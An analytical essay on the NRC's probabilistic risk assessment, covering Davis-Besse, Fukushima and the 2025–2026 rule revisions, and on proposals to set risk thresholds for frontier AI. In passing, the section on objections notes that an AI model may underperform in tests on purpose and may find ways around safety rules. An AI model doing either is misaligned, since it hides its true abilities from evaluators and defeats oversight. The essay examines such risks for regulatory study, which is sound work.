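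In 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina was found to have cracks in its nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A crack around a nozzle can make it break off, leaving a hole through which the reactor loses water. The NRC asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

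The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so its staff borrowed the five principles from Regulatory Guide 1.174. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first, compliance with existing requirements, and they later doubted that it met even that one. They drafted a shutdown order, but FirstEnergy then offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted the offer within days, though one of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing". The named operator turned out to have other duties.

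NRC staff had estimated the risk by multiplying the yearly frequency of a nozzle failure by the probability that such a failure would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054,

or 54 in a million per year. For the seven extra weeks, they put the added probability of core damage at 5 in a million. (A simple proportion gives about 7 in a million.)

When the plant shut down, workers found cracked nozzles and, beside one of them, a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in at that spot. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

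GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, found four faults in the estimate and its use:

1. It left out corrosion. NRC staff evidently thought leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave harmless dry deposits, although French plants had found such corrosion during the previous decade.
2. It had no uncertainty analysis. The consultants thought a proper one would have shown a range so wide that the estimate was of questionable value.
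3. It exceeded the NRC's own limits. The yearly figure was more than five times the level above which the agency does not normally consider a change. The seven-week figure was ten times the guideline for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.
4. Nobody had laid down how much weight it should carry. Some officials relied largely on the estimate, and one said he had ignored it.

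These faults lie more in how the NRC used its procedure than in the procedure itself. Four of the five principles, including the numerical one, pointed towards a shutdown from the start. So did a deterministic requirement. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the wall of the cooling system, and NRC staff thought the plant was probably leaking. But the agency wanted direct proof, which it could get only by shutting the plant down to look. The first fault, however, is a limit of PRA itself, the uncertainty from omitted causes that NRC staff had acknowledged in 1998.

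The oversight process missed the corrosion as well. From April 2000 until the discovery, all of Davis-Besse's ratings were green. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it gave the plant less attention. One indicator measures coolant leakage, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, when the rules allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Inspectors had seen that boric acid was on the vessel head and was clogging air-monitor filters, but they did not know what this might mean. When the NRC adopted the new process, it had also dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion control, because inspectors had rarely had time to use it. In 2003, the NRC rated the corrosion finding red.

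The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft was unbalanced, and it rejected two of the five recommendations, including one calling for guidance on shutdown decisions. It required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. But it indefinitely postponed a study of how to estimate the risk from passive parts such as the vessel head, the gap in the 2001 estimate.

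### Fukushima and the dispute over reliability

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. This was another instance of the shared-cause problem, on a much larger scale. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

The NRC set up a task force, which published *Recommendations for Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century* in July 2011. The task force judged US plants safe to keep running but described the rules for accidents beyond the design basis as a "patchwork". The NRC had added these rules one at a time, such as the one on station blackout, and had left other measures to voluntary industry programmes. The task force's first recommendation was a single coherent framework that balanced defence in depth with risk estimates.

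The Commission acted mainly on the specific lessons. In 2012 it ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power, to fit better instruments in their spent fuel pools and, at plants with certain older containments, to improve the vents. It treated the first recommendation separately. In 2014 it rejected the staff's main proposals for carrying out that recommendation, and in 2016 it decided to keep the existing patchwork framework. A 2019 rule made the portable equipment a lasting requirement, but the Commission voted three to two to remove a provision that would have required plants to protect the equipment against newly recalculated flood and earthquake hazards.

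Fukushima also revived the older argument about whether anyone can know how reliable a reactor is. In *Empires Built on Sand* (2021), John Downer, who studies technological risk, and the physicist M. V. Ramana argued that nobody can. Regulators need to know that catastrophic accidents are extraordinarily rare, but tests and experience cannot establish this directly. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of accident happens less than once in a million reactor-years would take about three million reactor-years without one, which is 30,000 years for 100 reactors. Regulators therefore rely on calculations, which depend on judgements that nobody can fully check: that analysts have thought of every important failure, that tests resemble real conditions, and that backups will fail independently.

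Downer and Ramana compared reactors with airliners, for which regulators make similarly strong claims. They argued that the claims about airliners are credible because airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for millions of hours, investigators study the crashes, and manufacturers change their designs slowly. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide a similar record. If they are right, governments should not plan as though a severe accident were too unlikely to matter.

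George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later became an NRC commissioner, had already given the usual reply in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argued that critics should judge PRA as regulators use it, alongside traditional requirements and after peer review. Its main value is in showing which accident sequences matter most and what engineers should fix, as WASH-1400 had done with the two valves at Surry.

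This reply works well for rankings but is less convincing for the NRC's numerical limits, which depend on the absolute size of an estimate because they compare it with a fixed number. Rankings can also fail by leaving out a risk, as the NRC's 2001 estimate for Davis-Besse left out corrosion of the vessel head.

### The rewriting of the rules, 2025–2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. It called for final rules within 18 months and for decisions on new reactor applications to take no more than 18 months. By September 2026 the revision covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents.

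One of the largest pieces, Part 53, was already under way. Congress had asked in 2019 for a licensing framework that did not assume a conventional water-cooled reactor, and the NRC approved the final rule in March 2026. Applicants can choose it in place of the older rules. It departs from them in several ways, according to NRC's *Part 53*, a summary of the rule:

- It does not impose the single-failure rule. The NRC relies instead on risk evaluations, defence in depth and monitoring of the plant's performance.
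- It requires an explicit assessment of risk but not necessarily a PRA. Applicants may use a PRA, another systematic method or a combination.
- It provides a way to put a reactor in a densely populated area, after an assessment of the risks and benefits to society.

The second point is a little surprising, because this rule goes furthest towards risk-informed licensing. Allowing a less complete method makes sense for a very small reactor whose worst accident would do little harm, since a simple calculation of that accident may be enough. For a larger reactor, an applicant using such a method would have to justify more, because the single-failure rule no longer provides a backstop.

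The NRC's list of the rule's main provisions contains no numerical limit on a plant's overall risk. The 2024 draft had asked each applicant to propose a measure of overall risk and a target for it, subject to NRC approval. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency changed its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule. NRC officials expected reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, calls the rule a viable pathway but says its next test is whether developers choose it.

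On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its main reactor rules, with 17 sets of changes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes them in detail. A second broad proposal followed in September, which gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, summarises. Both mix changes that rest on risk estimates with changes that mainly save time or money:

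| Change | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners may use PRA to show that a plant change needs no prior NRC approval | Proposed, July | Risk estimates, with defence in depth and safety margins |
| Earthquake requirements vary with a plant's risk | Proposed, September | Risk estimates |
| Site permits no longer expire after 20 years | Proposed, July | Convenience for developers |
| More building work may start before a licence | Proposed, July | Faster construction, limited to work without safety significance |
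| Applicants may reuse safety approvals from the Energy or War departments | Final, October | Faster review |

Letting a site permit last indefinitely is meant to save time, and it does little harm if the owner has to update old flood and earthquake data before building, as the proposal requires. But it is not risk-informed regulation, even though the NRC presented it in the same package. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the July proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", and he expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

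The inspection cuts are harder to classify. On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved changes that, together with earlier and related ones, reduce baseline inspection by 38%, from 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250. Security inspection falls by 50%, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Every site keeps two resident inspectors. By 2028, plant owners will take over from the NRC in running the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

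King's paper cited performance data in support. Precursor events, which bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Since 2020, rapid reactor shutdowns had occurred at about half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green had been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC had re-evaluated its security thresholds.

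This is good evidence that plants' performance has improved. It is weaker evidence that they need less inspection, because plants achieved these results under the fuller programme, and the number of findings depends on how much inspectors look. The Commission also raised the threshold for documenting minor findings. Owners must still correct the faults, but the early signs at Davis-Besse were also minor, and their significance was clear only when someone put them together. At least one NRC employee formally objected to the new threshold. Speed also played a part. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the decision, tells staff to prepare inspectors for licensing work as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".

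Outside critics have mostly objected to the pace and combined effect of the changes. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) accepted the aim of faster licensing but warned against damaging public confidence in the NRC's independence. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf were more critical in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argued that governments and companies were using the AI race and data centres' electricity demand to justify weaker nuclear safety rules and rushed licensing.

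In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, supported efficient, risk-informed regulation but doubted that the agency had adequately evaluated the cumulative effect on safety. They were especially concerned about a separate proposal to drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed dose thresholds. NRC officials said the duty was open-ended and had led to excessive caution at very low doses. Kaptur and Murray also asked what level of performance would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed. Herrera's memo allows inspection requirements to be restored after "a significant decline in safety performance" but doesn't give a number.

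## Proposals to apply the nuclear approach to frontier AI, 2023–2026

People who cite the NRC as a model for AI may mean the agency or its method. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an AI agency like the NRC in June 2026. In September, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) cited the NRC as a precedent in *The AI Regulatory Commission* and sketched a commission, perhaps of five members, that could make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders. He left open whether it should license AI and did not discuss how it would decide that a model was safe enough. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style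 safeguards*). He blamed OpenAI's culture more than a lack of rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

The researchers who borrow the method have worked it out in much more detail.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. A company might require stronger security before it releases a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm itself.

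*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a company can test what its model can do. But capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A company that ignores likelihood may also end up with strict safeguards for one capability and lax ones for another that is just as dangerous.

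In most industries they looked at, companies compare each major decision directly with a risk threshold. They cite the NRC as an exception, because it uses its safety goals to help choose the safeguards that all plants must have. This is right about the goals, though the NRC also applies numerical limits to individual requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Their proposal for AI follows the indirect route:

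1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold.
2. Analysts map the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, much as event trees and fault trees do for a reactor.
3. They estimate the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it.

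Koessler and her co-authors want the estimates to inform the fourth step without deciding it, which makes the scheme risk-informed rather than risk-based in the NRC's terms. Companies would weigh the estimates alongside expert judgement and design principles such as defence in depth. A company with good reason to distrust the estimates might keep a capability threshold even when they suggest it is too lax. Koessler and her co-authors also allow for comparing a model's estimated risk directly with the risk threshold, but exceeding it might only oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests.

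### An illustrative case

Suppose criminals make ten serious attempts a year to disable a power grid, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. A new AI model raises that chance to 0.3%. The number of extra successes per year is

10 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.02,

or one every 50 years. It would also be true that the model triples the risk, but Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. As they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

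Suppose the regulator has set a limit of 0.01 extra successes a year. The model is at twice the limit, so the company needs safeguards that at least halve the added chance of success. The company can also work backwards from the limit to a capability threshold. With ten attempts a year, the limit allows an added chance of 0.1 percentage points per attempt. Experts can judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to help attackers that much, and those tasks define the threshold.

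Nobody knows either input well. The table shows how the result changes if the number of attempts and the added chance are each wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Extra successes per year (illustrative) | Added chance 0.02% | Added chance 0.2% | Added chance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt a year | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 10 attempts a year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 attempts a year | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

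The estimate ranges from one extra success in 5,000 years to two every year. The extremes are less likely than the middle, since both inputs would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each tenfold band is a 95% range on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the result is about 0.0008 to 0.5 extra successes a year. The limit of 0.01 is well within that range.

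The central estimate here is twice the limit, whereas Surry's early-death estimate had a 25-fold margin, and the calculation cannot show whether the model is acceptable. It is more useful for comparing safeguards. A safeguard that removes 90% of the added chance cuts the result tenfold in every cell of the table, whichever cell is right.

### Combining estimates with fixed requirements

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reviewed five industries and found that all of them combine probabilistic and deterministic methods, in different proportions:

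| Industry | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant must withstand listed accidents under pessimistic assumptions | PRA of the whole plant |
| Aviation | Aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of each hazard's likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Banks must survive a specified severe recession | Estimates of how often losses will exceed a given amount |
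| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring likelihood | Estimates of yearly losses, which insurers want |
| US Navy submarines | Documented proof that the hull meets fixed requirements | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

They conclude that AI regulation should also mix the two, and the nuclear history supports that. They go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that requiring deterministic proofs of safety against them would match common practice elsewhere.

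NRC practice does not support the claim about zero. A reactor that passes a deterministic test could still melt down, which is why it has a containment. Touzet and colleagues themselves describe nuclear deterministic analysis as a pass/fail judgement on a bounded set of accidents. The NRC's safety goals also accept a small added risk of death, and US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours. The submarine programme comes closest to the position of Touzet and colleagues because it refuses to certify a boat on the basis of a probability, but it promises only "maximum reasonable assurance".

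The difference matters because Touzet and her co-authors doubt that current AI could meet a deterministic standard. Developers can't list every serious accident for a system with so many uses, a model may find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore want urgent research into AI whose safety developers can prove. If the goal is zero probability, regulators probably do have to wait for that research. NRC-style requirements are less demanding. For example, a regulator could require that a thief with one employee's password cannot copy a model, or that a company can shut a model down after its main monitoring system fails. Inspectors could test both today, though passing would not show that a system is safe from accidents nobody had listed.

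### From a tolerance to a test score

Engineers can't directly measure whether a model meets a limit such as "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage." *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) translates such a limit into pairs of indicators. Each pair has a *key risk indicator*, which is a proxy for the danger and usually a score on a test of ability, and a *key control indicator*, which is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have security at level 3 of a published scale to stay within that limit.

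Any two of the tolerance, the risk score and the required safeguards determine the third. If a company can't reach the required level of safeguards, it has to pause development until it can. Few safeguards are available against the worst harms, so Campos and colleagues expect a model's ability to be the main thing a company can adjust.

Justifying the 60% is the hard part. They propose surveying experts on which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, ten percentage points, but acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. An indicator can also miss the danger entirely, as the NRC's all-green ratings did at Davis-Besse.

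*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from PRA. A neural network has no equivalent of pumps and valves with known failure rates. Its developer may soon retrain it, and it may fail in ways that no analyst included in a fault tree.

Their version drops the component data and keeps the pathways. Assessors work through a catalogue of a system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the rest stayed fixed. They consider harm from dangerous abilities and from failures at useful tasks. Then they trace each pathway to its consequences and place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, recording their evidence and assumptions.

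Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their bands overstate certainty less than a precise figure would. But in the grid example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 would run from the limit to ten times the limit. Broad bands are therefore better suited to deciding which pathways to study than to approving a model close to the limit.

### Principles, rules and the law so far

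Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, would also develop frontier AI rules in the opposite order to the NRC. They would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and make the rules more specific as good practice emerges. The NRC began with detailed engineering rules and later gave plants more freedom in how they meet a standard.

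The AEC and AI regulators both started with little data, but the AEC understood the physics. It could specify a pipe break that a plant had to withstand, require a safety margin, and expect the rule to remain sensible for decades. Schuett and his co-authors assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and that safety practices are immature, so a detailed rule written now could soon be obsolete or wrong. They acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Regulators would also need to supervise closely how companies apply the principles, since companies have reasons to underinvest in safety. Schuett and his co-authors suggest basing some regulators permanently in developers' offices, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at plants.

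As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a measure of size. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate serious risks, but they define their own criteria for accepting those risks. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act limits how likely such an incident may be.

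Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described the first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, as essentially a federal form of the two state laws. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and so it sets no binding risk limit. The revised bill and two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The regulator would have to decide how much danger justifies blocking a model, and could use a risk threshold to do so.

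### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that there is too little failure data and that the systems change too fast for data to help. Koessler and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of risk thresholds, so they don't want an estimate to decide anything alone. They propose collecting records of near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. WASH-1400 also began with poor data and still found the two dangerous valves at Surry. That example is only partly reassuring, because the valves stayed the same long enough for someone to fix them, while an AI company may replace a model within months. An analysis of attackers' methods or of a company's security might stay useful longer than an analysis of one model.

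Adversaries are a more serious problem for the analogy. The NRC's safety goals exclude sabotage, but deliberate misuse is one of the main harms that AI thresholds are meant to limit. Attackers also respond to the technology. If the model in the grid example attracted more criminals and attempts rose from 10 to 30 a year, successes would rise from 0.01 to 0.09, an increase of 0.08 instead of 0.02. Touzet and her co-authors report that cybersecurity analysts face the same difficulty because attackers adapt, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete. An AI model may also behave like an adversary by underperforming in tests.

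The best answer is to rely on fixed security requirements where estimates are weakest, as the NRC did. Even when analysts can only guess how many attackers there will be, they can still estimate how much a model helps a given attacker, partly through tests with volunteers.

Companies also have a motive to produce low estimates, particularly if a high one would delay a product. General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion shows how wrong a manufacturer's estimate can be. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also split a scenario into steps and give each to different people, so that one group estimates how much a model helps someone acquire a biological agent and another estimates how much it helps with release. This makes it harder to manipulate the overall estimate, but whoever defines the steps can still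 leave one out. Campos and his co-authors propose adding independent auditors and a chief risk officer who does not make the decisions under review. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI companies' investments in their own nuclear suppliers could also create conflicts of interest and weaken safety culture at the plants.

Heidy Khlaaf has argued since 2023 that companies which compare AI to nuclear power should accept the requirements of nuclear assurance. An operator has to define what a system is for, identify its hazards and show that it is safe before switching it on. A general-purpose model has no single defined use, so its developer cannot complete the first step in the usual sense. On this view, applying nuclear regulation faithfully to AI would keep many current models off the market.

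One reply is to narrow the claim. Koessler and her co-authors would have regulators specify which harms count and prioritize single events that cause great damage. A developer might then show only that its model gives no meaningful help with certain attacks. This test is workable, but Wisakanto and her co-authors warn that assessors tend to choose a convenient scope and leave out risks outside it. Khlaaf's objection seems right for any broad claim that a highly capable model is safe. Campos and his co-authors wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a way to provide strong safety guarantees for large language models.

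Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objects from the opposite side that the NRC blocked nuclear power and that a similar regulator would block AI. *Radical Optionality* attributes a fuller version of this argument to sceptics of regulation, who say that barriers to nuclear power kept people burning dirtier fuels and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

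"Blocked" is too strong, since the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. They entered service in 2023 and 2024 after long construction delays and cost overruns. The charge also fits the older fixed rules better than the risk-informed method, which the NRC has used to relax requirements that added little safety, recently in Part 53. But the critics are right that a limit on the harm from reactors does not count the harm from not building them. Koessler and her co-authors would allow a higher risk threshold where the benefits are greater, which requires measuring the benefits. The maritime regulators they cite used company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.
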